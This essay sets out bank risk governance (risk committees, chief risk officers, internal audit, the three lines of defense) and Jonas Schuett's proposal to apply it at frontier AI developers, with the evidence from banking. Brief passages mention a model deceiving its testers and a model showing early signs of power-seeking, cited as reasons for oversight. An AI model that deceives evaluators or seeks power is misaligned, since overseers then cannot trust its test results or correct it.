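# Board risk committees, chief risk officers and the three lines of defense: applying bank risk governance to frontier AI developers

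## How banks divide responsibility for risk

Risk governance is the assignment of who in an organization owns, checks and oversees risk. The methods by which people measure or reduce a risk are a separate matter: a bank can have excellent models of its loan losses and still have nobody whose job is to tell the directors what the models show. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008 banks rebuilt their risk governance, partly because the law made them, around a risk committee of the board, a chief risk officer, an internal audit team and a division of labor that goes by the name "three lines of defense". Since 2022 Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, has argued with co-authors that frontier AI developers should adopt the same arrangement. (Schuett now publishes as Jonas Freund; a frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models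 at or near the highest level of capability.)

### The board's information problem

A bank's board of directors approves its strategy, oversees its chief executive and answers for its soundness. Non-executive directors, part-time members who hold no job in the bank's management, do much of the overseeing. In February 2009 the British prime minister asked the banker David Walker to examine how well such boards had worked. In *A review of corporate governance in UK banks*, Walker (2009) called for non-executives as a group to give more time than had been normal, and for several of them on each major bank's board to commit at least 30 to 36 days a year. A director who commits that much time still spends only six or seven working weeks a year on a bank whose executives are there every day. The executives also prepare the papers that the directors read, so a director who doubts a figure will usually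 have to ask the people who produced it.

Walker thought this had mattered in the crisis. In Walker's view, the critical failures at many banks had less to do with conventional compliance and audit than with defective information flow, defective analytical tools and poor judgement about what the information meant. Sending directors more paper would not have fixed this, and Walker warned against overloading them. But a short summary makes directors even more dependent on whoever decides what goes into it. Germany, Switzerland and the Benelux countries have two-tier boards, in which a supervisory board sits apart from management, but to Walker the supervisory board's members did not seem assured of good and timely information either.

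The bank model responds by giving directors people of their own to ask. The board risk committee is a permanent committee of directors that oversees the bank's risk management on the board's behalf. It advises the board on risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk that the board has decided the bank may take, and it watches whether management stays inside that limit. The board cannot hand over its responsibility along with the work, as the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026) makes explicit. (The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is the international body that writes common standards for bank supervisors.)

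The chief risk officer (CRO) is the most senior executive responsible for risk management and tells the board's risk committee how much risk the bank is running. Colleagues may put pressure on an executive who brings bad news to directors, and most of the Basel Committee's guidance on the role addresses that pressure. It says the CRO should not run a business that earns revenue or hold a second executive job, and should be able to meet the risk committee without executive directors present. The board or its risk committee should approve the CRO's pay, budget and dismissal. A bank that removes its CRO should disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

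That still leaves the directors relying on the CRO's account of risk, which internal audit can check independently. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, distinguishes two uses of the term. Loosely, it covers any audit that a company carries out on itself. In corporate governance, it means a specific team, independent of senior management, that tells the board whether risk management works. This team, usually led by a chief audit executive (CAE), gives the board assurance, which is an independent judgement on whether controls are adequate and effective. The Basel Committee also wants internal auditors to assess the quality of risk reporting to the board, which helps the directors judge how far they can trust the CRO's account.

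Internal audit normally reports its findings to the audit committee, a separate group of directors that also oversees financial reporting. Before the crisis, many British banks had left risk to that committee as well. Walker argued for separating the two, for two reasons. The first was that an audit committee mostly looks back, checking whether the accounts are right and whether staff carried out the policies the board adopted, while decisions about risk appetite concern losses that have not happened yet. Some of those losses come from sources that nobody has measured, such as a market whose buyers all vanish overnight. The second was that new accounting and control duties had left audit committees with too much to do.

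The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales doubted the proposal, telling Walker that relying heavily on committees could encourage boards to delegate too much of their discussion of risk. Walker kept the committee but insisted that the whole board remained accountable. He also wanted the chair of the audit committee to take part in the risk committee's work. Where the boundary between the two committees was unclear, he preferred both covering a subject to neither covering it.

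### One loan and the three lines

The three lines of defense extend the same separation down through the bank. The first line takes and manages risk, the second supports and challenges the first, and the third independently checks both. For example, suppose a bank's lending desk wants to lend $200 million to a property developer.

The lending desk is the first line. It judges whether the developer can repay, sets the price, records the exposure and monitors the loan until it is repaid. The desk owns the risk throughout. If the developer defaults, the desk cannot blame the risk department for missing the problem, because the Basel Committee holds business units accountable for the risks they take and does not want them to leave the critical thinking to others.

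The risk department, which the CRO heads, belongs to the second line. So does the compliance department, which would check that the loan is legal. The risk staff form their own view of the developer. They also see the total of the bank's other property loans, which the desk may not see. A sound loan can still take the bank past its limit for property, and the risk department may then tell the desk to shrink the loan or hedge it. If the bank decides to exceed the limit anyway, the risk department should report the exception to the board and keep monitoring the position.

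How deeply the CRO should be involved in lending decisions is less settled. In some banks the CRO sits on the credit committee that approves loans, and so learns early what the bank is taking on and has some influence over it. But a CRO who voted for the $200 million loan will find it awkward to criticize it a year later. The Basel Committee reports that some banks have found it better to let the CRO veto loans but not approve them, and Walker also wanted the CRO to have a veto where necessary. The Basel Committee applies the same reasoning to more junior staff, saying that risk managers who used to work on the lending desk should not oversee activities they were once responsible for.

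Internal audit, the third line, has no say in whether the developer gets the loan. Some months later, the auditors might review a sample of loan files that includes this one. They would check whether the desk documented the developer's finances, whether the risk department carried out a review or somebody merely signed the form, whether the board heard that the limit had been exceeded, and whether the property exposure in the CRO's latest report matches the loan book. They report their findings to the audit committee, and management may not interfere. If the CRO's figure was too low, the directors learn this from people who had no part in making the loan or in reporting on it.

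Only the desk and the risk department can stop the developer's loan before the bank hands over the money. Internal audit tests whether the arrangement works in general, and it may never look at most of the bank's loans. The military name "three lines of defense" is therefore a little misleading, because it implies that all three lines get a chance to stop each bad loan.

### Origins and spread

Nobody is sure who invented the three lines of defense. Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, mentions theories that trace the idea to the military, sport and quality control. The Basel Committee recommended something similar in its 1999 guidance. The first explicit mention was probably in 2003, either in a report by the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, or in a paper by Roman Kräussl. Many risk professionals heard of the idea only after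 the financial crisis, when supervisors began to recommend it.

Most practitioners know the version of the scheme that the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, published in 2013. The institute revised it in 2020 and renamed it the Three Lines Model. The revised model has four actors: the governing body (in a company, the board), management, internal audit, and outside providers of assurance such as external auditors. Management includes both the first and second lines, but not internal audit, which is the third.

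The Basel Committee, which has kept the older name, instead counts risk management among the functions whose responsibilities are independent of management, although it also describes the CRO as a senior manager. The classification bears on the directors' original difficulty. If the CRO is one of the managers, the CRO's report is still management's account of itself, though a better-protected one, and the board has a greater need for internal audit.

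Surveys suggest that the model has spread well beyond banking. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% said their organization followed the institute's version. That figure excludes respondents who did not know the model, so it probably overstates adoption. In a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said they had implemented the model, including 96% of those at financial institutions. Respondents to both surveys were auditors, who have a guaranteed place in the model. The results are good evidence that companies have the three lines on their organization charts, but they don't show whether the lines do their job, which critics of the model have discussed at length.

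### What the law requires

Walker presented his recommendations as best practice and did not ask for a new statute on risk committees. He recommended that every bank or life insurer in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, have a board risk committee separate from its audit committee. He also recommended that a CRO serve the board and report to the risk committee as well as to the chief executive or finance chief. Removing the CRO would require the board's agreement.

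The United States went further and legislated. Section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, directs the Federal Reserve to require risk committees at large bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. The Federal Reserve did so in Regulation YY. The current text, in the eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies*, covers companies with average total assets of $100 billion or more. The committee's only function must be to oversee risk management. It must meet at least quarterly and keep records of its decisions. At least one member must have experience managing risk at large, complex financial firms.

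The rule is strictest about the committee's chair, who must be an independent director, must not have worked for the company in the previous three years, and must not be a close relative of anyone who was recently one of its executive officers. The CRO needs the same kind of experience as the expert member and must report directly to both the committee and the chief executive. This requirement addresses the information problem by giving directors reports on risk that do not pass through the chief executive, who still has the CRO to help manage the company. A parallel part of the regulation requires the same two reporting lines at companies with between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023).

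Regulation YY requires the CRO's pay to be consistent with an objective assessment of risk, but its section on the CRO does not specify who may dismiss the CRO. Both Walker and the Basel Committee wanted the board to decide this. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) replaced guidance from 2010 and set out the roles of business units, risk managers and internal auditors as the three lines. According to a summary of the same title by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee, the board or its risk committee should approve the CRO's appointment and dismissal. The 2026 guidance calls for every systemically important bank to have a risk committee with a majority of independent members. None of this guidance binds a bank until its own country adopts it.

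In the European Union, Article 76 of the Capital Requirements Directive requires significant banks to set up a risk committee made up entirely of board members without executive duties. It also bars a bank from removing its head of risk management without the prior approval of the board in its supervisory role.

As of July 2026, the Federal Reserve had not amended Regulation YY's requirements for risk committees since 2019. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has proposed applying its own risk governance guidelines to fewer banks. KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026) describes these guidelines, which date from 2014, as setting out roles for the three lines (front line units, risk management and internal audit). They apply to banks with $50 billion or more in assets. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising that threshold to $700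 billion, while keeping the power to include a smaller bank if it finds the bank's operations highly complex or especially risky. According to KPMG, the change is expected to reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to 8.

In August 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation finalized standards that direct examiners to material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The regulators want examiners to pay less attention to process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. But risk governance consists largely of process and documentation, such as charters, minutes, reporting lines and records of who challenged whom. An examiner who finds that a bank's risk department approves every loan without challenge may now have less ground for criticism until the loans themselves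 look dangerous.

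## The proposal for AI developers and the arguments for it

Schuett and his co-authors developed the proposal in three papers. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (preprint 2022, revised journal version 2023), Schuett assigns the teams of an AI company to the three lines and argues that this arrangement would reduce risk. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023, revised 2024), he focuses on the third line, internal audit, and makes a longer case for it. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed experts about companies that are trying to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks). The experts gave their opinions on whether such companies should have a board risk committee, a CRO and an internal audit team,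 and on 47 other practices.

Schuett's aim is to prevent harm to society. He is less interested in protecting the company from lawsuits or bad publicity, although he notes that preventing an accident can sometimes do both.

### The organization chart

The sample chart in the three-lines paper looks much like a bank's:

| Line | Teams | Senior executive | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Research and product development | Chief scientific officer or chief technology officer | Chief executive |
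| Second | Risk management; legal and compliance | CRO; chief compliance officer | The CRO reports to the chief executive and the board risk committee |
| Third | Internal audit | CAE | Audit committee |

In Schuett's first line, responsibility for risks starts with the senior researcher who leads a project at a research lab, or with the manager of a product at a big technology company. It then rises through the heads of research or product areas to the chief scientific officer or chief technology officer. He advises against dividing responsibility between executives at the top, because sharing dilutes it.

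The first line does much of what outsiders would call AI safety work. It tests models for dangerous capabilities, fine-tunes them to behave better, restricts who can use them and protects their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Schuett's example of a research head is the head of alignment, whose job is to make models behave as their developers intend.

The CRO would be solely accountable for the risk management process, while the heads of research and product would remain responsible for the risks themselves. The CRO's team would draft policies, train staff, supply expertise that the researchers lack, and challenge the researchers' judgements. Lawyers belong to the second line if they only advise, and to the first if they make decisions.

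Schuett also thinks companies should avoid giving second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics, policy or governance teams, which rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. This advice looks hard to follow. He expects the second line to know, for example, how to evaluate dangerous capabilities, and most people at an AI developer who know how to do this probably work on safety already. A developer would have to move some of them into the risk department or ask the department to challenge tests it could not run itself. When he wrote, research labs usually had no dedicated risk team. He noted one exception, OpenAI's Preparedness team, which was new in 2023 and dealt only with catastrophic risks.

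Most big technology companies already had internal auditors, but they often neglected the risks of AI to society. Schuett suggests assigning some of them to AI. Research labs would have to start an internal audit team, or at least give one person the job. The auditors would interview research leads, sit in on meetings and commission outside testers. They would also review how well the three lines were working and the company's safety framework, which is its published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards.

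### A disputed test result

In a fictional example, a developer plans to release a model in ten days. Its safety framework requires stronger safeguards if the model scores 60% or more on a test of how well it helps novices with laboratory work relevant to biological weapons. The research team runs the test twice, giving the model different instructions each time, and it scores 52% and then 63%. The research lead averages the two, gets 57.5% and recommends releasing the model on schedule. The chief scientific officer agrees.

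The CRO's team objects to using the average. Somebody trying to make a weapon would keep whichever instructions worked best, so the team thinks the relevant score is 63%. The research lead replies that the higher score may be a fluke and that repeating the test properly would take three weeks. The CRO cannot settle the argument but sends the chief executive and the board's risk committee both scores, an account of the disagreement and the opinion that the company should wait.

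The internal auditors, meanwhile, have spent several months studying how the company tests its models in general. They found that the researchers who train a model also choose the instructions for testing it. With the last two models, the researchers stopped trying new instructions as soon as they had a score below the trigger. The CAE tells the audit committee that the company's scores probably understate what its models can do. This is the division of labor Schuett has in mind, in which the CAE tells the board how far to trust the CRO's report.

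Without the CRO, the directors would hear a single score, 57.5%, from executives who want to release the model. They would know from the auditors that the company's tests tend to produce scores that are too low, but not that anyone disputed the result for this model. Without the CAE, they would know about the dispute and might assume that the right figure was between 52% and 63%. Both sides are arguing over tests that the research team designed, so the CRO may not realize that even 63% is too low.

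The two warnings go to different committees, so someone has to put them together. Schuett wants internal and external reviewers to coordinate their work and combine their reports where appropriate, but he says little about how the committees should do so. Walker's recommendation that the chair of the audit committee take part in the risk committee's work would help.

### Why it might reduce risk

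In the three-lines paper, Schuett gives three arguments that the model would reduce risk. He warns that they rest largely on plausibility because good evidence is lacking.

One argument is that the model would expose risks that nobody is managing. Two teams may each assume that the other is handling a problem, or the person responsible may lack the time or knowledge to handle it. Assigning every risk to someone should reveal some of these gaps, and internal auditors can look for others. In response to the possible objection that such gaps are rare or concern only minor risks, Schuett points to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, including some classified as moderate or severe. He finds it plausible that gaps contributed to some of these incidents, but he knows of no public data on whether they did and concedes that the point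 is speculative. To the objection that able and willing staff matter more than structure, he replies that a company needs both. He seems to have become slightly less confident that the model would uncover some gaps, which he called "likely" in the preprint and only "plausible" in the journal version.

Schuett is more persuaded by the argument that auditors would discover practices that look good on paper but fail in use. Companies might object that they are already careful when the stakes are high, and they do assess their most advanced models extensively before release. Schuett accepts this for the obvious cases but doubts it where human error or a deliberate attempt to get around a safeguard could defeat the procedure. Companies might also say that some of their staff already do what internal auditors do, but as far as he knows, those people have other main duties and are not independent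 of management.

In the audit paper, Schuett applies this argument to tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer may never have tested for the capability that turns out to matter, and a model may behave differently in use than it did in the laboratory. The people who run the tests often built the model and want to see it released. Schuett adds that a model could deceive its testers. He suggests that auditors examine how the company chooses its tests, try to predict later results from early ones, and challenge biased interpretations when staff discuss the results. Auditors with the expertise could also test models for deception, but that is closer to research than to auditing, and few existing internal auditors could do it.

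Auditors are better equipped to check whether a company keeps its promises. In 2024 the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all contained commitments to pause if safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely costly, so the staff who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. They might follow the framework's steps without asking whether their conclusion was right. Schuett proposes that auditors attend the meetings, interview the people involved and read the documents. This is probably the best use for internal audit at an AI developer, because auditors in other industries already know how to check whether people followed a procedure seriously.

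The third argument is that the board would be better informed. Directors can replace a chief executive or block a partnership, but they need to know when to do so. Schuett's cautionary example is OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. The directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information from them, and some had to resign after an outcry. Schuett does not claim that internal auditors would have changed the outcome. Auditors would normally review how the company manages risk, and might never have seen what Altman told the directors in private.

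Internal auditors could also hear concerns from staff who have nobody else to tell. Schuett imagines an engineer who sees early signs of power-seeking in a model and whose research lead threatens to fire them if they speak up. An internal auditor is independent of the research lead and can take the matter to the board. Because the auditor works for the company, the engineer doesn't have to give sensitive information to an outsider. Schuett acknowledges that this is not a typical role for internal audit.

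### External auditors and the limits of internal ones

Schuett wants external audits in addition to internal ones. An outside auditor could also inform the board and would be more independent than any employee. But he argues that outsiders may lack context, that companies may refuse to show them sensitive work such as unfinished research, and that an external audit usually assesses a company at a single point in time.

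Two of those three weaknesses might not last. Schuett later worked on *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which defines such auditing as rigorous third-party verification based on deep, secure access to non-public information. Its four levels of assurance range from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that would hold up even if someone tried to deceive the auditors. An outside auditor with that much access would no longer be shut out of sensitive work or limited to a snapshot, so internal audit would have less to add. According to the paper, however, even the best current third-party assessments fall well short of this.

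External auditors also protect against senior management capturing the internal audit team, a danger that Schuett concedes. The team may report to the board on paper while executives influence it informally. In other industries, people often complain that internal auditors intervene too late or side with the managers they are supposed to check. Schuett answers that this depends on how a company sets up the team and whom it hires. That is fair, but executives at most companies have some reason to prefer friendly auditors, even when the rules on reporting lines are good.

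Schuett concedes that internal audit would also slow developers down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4 in 2023. He thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, and that fixing them could have added weeks or months. He argues that such a delay can benefit the developer as well as the public, and cites the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example gives his argument little support, because investors were reacting to a product that looked bad, and a dangerous model may look excellent in a demonstration.

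The amount of friction depends on what the auditors examine, which Schuett largely left to others to work out. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models, of the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring) and of governance. In that comparison, audits of models gave the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they cost the most, caused the most delay and went out of date fastest. Audits of governance were much cheaper, and their findings lasted longer. The paper cites an estimate that major models came out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, auditors who examined a developer's tests once a year would miss about two releases in three. The paper therefore recommends auditing different things at different intervals.

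The benefits of internal audit depend on the auditors' skill. Few people know both frontier AI and internal audit, and when Schuett wrote, nobody had worked out a method for auditing frontier developers. He proposes training some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. Gomez and colleagues favor an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists, partly because the company can then decide how much sensitive information each specialist sees.

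Schuett does not expect commercial advantages to persuade many developers. In the three-lines paper, he doubts that adopting the model would make hiring much easier or, for research labs at the time, make financing much cheaper. Regulators and courts might think better of a company that had adopted it, but he expects most other people not to care. In the audit paper, he concludes that governments should not rely on voluntary adoption and may eventually need to require internal audit by law.

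### What experts thought in 2023

Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people to take their survey and received 51 responses between April 26 and May 8, 2023, including 25 from people who worked at AI labs. Respondents rated 50 statements about what the labs should do from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and could also answer "I don't know". They could skip 20 of the statements.

| Practice | Somewhat or strongly agreed | Mean rating | "I don't know" | Number who answered |
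|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | 81.1% | 1.39 | 10.8% | 37 |
| CRO | 78.9% | 1.38 | 10.5% | 38 |
| Internal audit team | 86.3% | 1.29 | 0% | 51 |

Among respondents who gave an opinion, about 91% favored a board risk committee, 88% a CRO and 86% internal audit. These differences are too small to mean much in a sample of this size. The overall percentages put internal audit first only because they count "I don't know" answers as not agreeing.

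Support for these practices was high, but so was support for nearly every other statement. The mean rating across all 50 statements was 1.39, the same as for the board risk committee and slightly higher than for the other two practices. Assessing a model's risks before deployment scored 1.90. No statement had a negative mean, and only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording contributed to the high agreement, since it is easier to agree that a company should have a CRO than to agree on what the CRO may veto.

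Respondents from AI labs gave the board risk committee a mean of 1.61 and internal audit only 1.12. Academics ranked them the other way round, at 1.00 and 1.73. These figures are weak evidence that the two groups disagree, because the sample included only about a dozen academics and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between sectors on any statement.

The sample was also purposive, meaning the researchers chose people for their expertise, and they acknowledge that they probably favored experts they already knew. The experts specialized in AI safety and governance, and some may have known little about corporate risk management. A quarter answered "I don't know" to a statement about enterprise risk management, which means managing all of a company's risks together. The researchers did not ask anyone to explain their ratings. The survey is decent evidence that the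 proposal was uncontroversial among AI governance specialists in 2023, but it cannot show whether it would work.

### The unspecified risk committee

The respondents who endorsed a board risk committee had only a one-line definition of it, and Schuett adds little elsewhere beyond the CRO's duty to report to the committee. He describes internal audit in far more detail, including its tasks, its independence, its likely problems and the skills its staff would need. American bank rules specify who may chair the risk committee, what experience at least one member must have and how often it must meet. An AI developer would have to decide such details for itself, including whether the expert member should know about AI or about risk management, and whether quarterly meetings were enough for a company that released models about as often.

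Schuett has asked this kind of question about ethics boards. *How to design an AI ethics board*, which he wrote with Reuel and Carlier, considers who should sit on the board, how it should reach decisions and whether those decisions should bind the company. He does not seem to have done the same for the risk committee. As of October 2026, GovAI's staff page for him, *Jonas Freund*, listed no paper on the subject, and his more recent work there concerned outside auditing and assessors embedded in AI companies.

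The proposal's largest omission is the risk committee's power over a release. Schuett notes that OpenAI's 2023 safety framework let the board overrule management, but that power belonged to the full board. In the fictional case, the CRO briefs the risk committee ten days before the release. The proposal leaves open whether the committee could stop the release itself, would have to persuade the full board, or could only advise the chief executive.

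## Whether risk committees and chief risk officers have made banks safer

In the three-lines paper, Schuett found little evidence that the three lines of defense work, although he describes them as best practice in many industries. He reports that there do not seem to be any high-quality studies of whether the scheme as a whole reduces risk, keeps directors informed or helps companies comply with rules on risk. He suggests this is partly because researchers cannot randomly assign companies to use the scheme, and because companies implement it in such different ways that they are hard to compare. Researchers may also prefer to study profits, since practitioners care mostly about those.

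Lacking direct evidence, Schuett treats past scandals and crises as weak evidence against the scheme and its lasting popularity as weak evidence for it. In banking, the popularity should probably count for very little, because American law has required large banks to have a risk committee since the 2008 financial crisis, whether or not they find it useful.

Internal audit has a somewhat better record. Schuett cites a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, which compared audited business units with unaudited units of the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. However, the survey was small, and managers may simply feel safer after an audit. Other studies he cites link internal audit to stronger controls and to the prevention and detection of fraud.

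Researchers have studied board risk committees and CROs more closely. Most of these studies cover American banks, which disclose their committees and executives in annual filings and whose share prices provide an imperfect daily measure of risk.

### Strong risk functions and calmer banks

The most encouraging results come from comparing strong risk functions with weak ones. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) scored the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies on an index of how they organized risk management. A bank scored higher if, for instance, its CRO was a member of its executive board. The main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored high in 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. In the published version, which covers 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year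 was also followed by lower tail risk, all else equal.

Careful banks may choose strong risk functions and would have been safe without them. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between cautious and bold banks but not differences that change. For example, a new, more cautious chief executive might promote the CRO and sell the bank's riskiest mortgage securities in the same year. The index would go up and tail risk would go down, even if the CRO had nothing to do with the sale. Ellul and Yerramilli also used changes at similar banks to predict changes in a bank's own index, assuming that banks copy one another for reasons unrelated to their own risks. That helps, unless all the banks were reacting to the same danger.

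Ellul and Yerramilli's index measures how much power and expertise a bank's CRO and risk committee had, so it cannot show what happens when a bank appoints its first CRO. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) points out that Ellul and Yerramilli counted a chief lending officer or chief compliance officer as a CRO if the job covered the whole company. By that definition, every bank in the sample had a CRO by 2008. Every bank also had a risk committee throughout the sample period.

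Part of a CRO's power comes from reporting to the board. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined the share returns of 372 American banks from July 2007 to December 2008. Neither a risk committee nor a CRO on the executive board made a significant difference. The study also had data on whom the CRO reported to at 85 mostly larger banks. These banks lost about 26% of their share value on average. After adjusting for size, capital and other characteristics, banks whose CRO reported to the board did about 24 percentage points better than the rest, and those whose CRO reported to the chief executive did about 28 points worse.

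These effects are very large, but they rest on very few banks. Only seven of the 85 had a CRO who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could account for much of the difference. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid way to correct for unmeasured differences between the banks. They also measured shareholder returns, which are related to safety but not the same as it. They did not separately examine CROs who report to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive, as American rules now require.

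The same paper also found, in its smaller sample, that having a risk committee was associated with worse returns, but each additional committee meeting in 2006 was associated with better ones. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that a committee had to meet six or seven times a year before a bank did better than it would have without one. The median committee met four times, which is also the legal minimum today. The sample included only about 20 committees, too few to justify basing a meeting schedule on this result, but the result is consistent with the idea that a committee can exist without doing much.

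### Chief risk officers and derivatives

CROs may even have made some banks riskier. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010 to find out why they bought so many new and complex derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other asset) before the crisis. According to a summary by the University of Toronto, where Pernell works, banks with a CRO used substantially more of the riskiest kinds, such as credit derivatives and swaps traded outside exchanges. They did not use more futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

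The researchers offer two explanations. One is that risk managers had lost influence during the 1990s boom and won it back by promising to maximize returns for a given level of risk. When banks promoted them to CRO, they already saw derivatives as a good way to do this. The other is moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to be irresponsible. Once a bank had a senior executive in charge of risk, its other managers may have felt less need to police themselves.

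Derivatives are an imperfect measure of risk, because banks can use them to hedge as well as to speculate. A bank might also have hired a CRO because it already planned to expand its derivatives business. Many Canadian banks appointed CROs before the crisis but had much less trouble with derivatives. Pernell wonders whether Canadian CROs had different professional aims or whether chief executives and investors there controlled them better.

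Ellul and Yerramilli, by contrast, found that banks with strong risk functions traded fewer derivatives going into the crisis. Both findings could be right, because many banks created the CRO post in the early 2000s to show regulators that they took risk seriously, and the title does not guarantee that a CRO is able or willing to stop the bank from taking risks.

### When the law required a committee

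The Dodd-Frank Act allowed a better test because it forced changes on banks that had not chosen them. The rules at the time required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a CRO as well. Some banks already complied when the act became law in 2010. Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared the change in risk at these banks with the change at banks that had to add a committee or CRO. Other parts of the act, such as stress tests, should have affected both groups, so any extra change at the banks that had to comply would probably be due to the committee or the CRO.

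They also compared banks with just over $10 billion in assets, which had to set up a risk committee, with banks just under that threshold, which did not have to. The two groups should otherwise be much alike.

Neither comparison showed that the requirements reduced risk. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) describes the same researchers' later results, which consist of 120 estimates using data up to 2018 and five measures of risk. The committee or CRO significantly reduced risk in 3% of the estimates, significantly increased it in 14%, and had no significant effect in the other 83%. Chance alone would produce a few significant results in each direction. The 14% looks more troubling, but those 17 estimates reuse the same banks, so they are not separate pieces of evidence that the requirements backfired.

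Banks became safer after the act, according to the 2019 working paper. The average bank also used the word "risk" more often in its annual report, 170 times for 2005 and 322 times for 2015. But according to a summary of the research by Drexel LeBow, the business school where Daniel works, this greater attention to risk was unrelated to the committee and CRO requirements.

This is the strongest causal evidence on the subject, and it suggests that a legal requirement is not enough to make banks safer. It is less informative about a company that wants a risk committee and gives it real work, because the banks that had to change were those that had gone without a committee or a CRO until Congress required them. Some may have complied with as little effort as they could. The researchers could not check this, because public documents showed whether a committee had an independent chair and met every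 quarter, but not whether its members understood risk management or whether the CRO really reported to both the committee and the chief executive.

### The right amount of risk

It may also be a mistake to judge a risk committee by whether risk falls. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues argue in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2026) that the committee's task is to make sure that the bank measures its risks reliably and stays within the limits the board has set. Suppose a board is willing to lose up to $1 billion in a very bad year. Managers estimate that the bank's current loans could lose $900 million, but the directors don't trust the estimate and won't allow more lending. A new risk committee examines how managers produce the estimate and concludes that it is reliable. The board then lets the bank lend more, so risk rises even though the committee has done its job.

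Stulz and colleagues therefore look for a reduction in excessive risk, meaning risk that does not earn the bank's shareholders enough to justify it. They measure this with the Sharpe ratio, which is the return on a bank's shares above the risk-free interest rate, divided by how much the return fluctuates.

This is a sensible way to judge a committee that works for shareholders. But if a bank fails, its shareholders can lose no more than they invested, while depositors, borrowers and sometimes taxpayers bear further losses. A committee could therefore raise the Sharpe ratio and still leave the bank taking more risk than the public would want. Congress passed Dodd-Frank to make the financial system more stable, so it is fair to judge the requirement by whether it made banks safer, and it seems not to have done so.

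Risk committees that existed before the financial crisis achieved little during it on either test. In 2006, 24 of the 61 banks in the sample with over $10 billion in assets had a risk committee. In 2007 and 2008, those 24 had neither lower risk nor higher Sharpe ratios than the others. Hines and Peters, who studied financial institutions that set up risk committees voluntarily between 1994 and 2008, had already concluded that the committees' effect was largely symbolic.

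Stulz and colleagues followed large banks from 2003 to 2018 and separated those that adopted a risk committee before 2010, presumably by choice, from those that did so later. The later adopters showed no reduction in risk. The researchers write in their abstract that the voluntary adopters had lower risk, but this somewhat overstates the result. These banks had lower tail risk, but their share prices fluctuated more from day to day. Their returns were also worse.

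The results are better for voluntary committees with expert members. Going from no experts to a committee that was half experts was associated with a fall in bad loans equal to 0.25% of the bank's assets, or half the 2006 average of 0.5% at banks with committees. Sharpe ratios were also higher. But a bank that sets up a committee early and fills it with experts is probably careful in other ways, so Stulz and colleagues cannot fully separate the committee's effect from the bank's character.

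Other studies of directors' expertise have mixed results. EconPol's *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (2024) reviews research that began with German banks, where Hau and Thum found that banks with more competent supervisory boards had smaller losses in the crisis. However, Aebi and colleagues found that American banks with more directors from banking and insurance did no better in the crisis and by some estimates did worse. Directors who understand complicated investments may spot a bad one sooner, or they may be more willing to approve it. Which happens probably depends on what directors think their job is.

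In 2017, Stulz and colleagues also interviewed 19 risk committee chairs at American financial companies, 14 of them at banks. The chairs dealt mainly with the CRO and often spoke to them between meetings. Even those whose boards had created a committee because of Dodd-Frank did not say they would hand its work back to the audit committee if they could. Stulz and colleagues conclude that the committees actively monitor management rather than merely approve its proposals.

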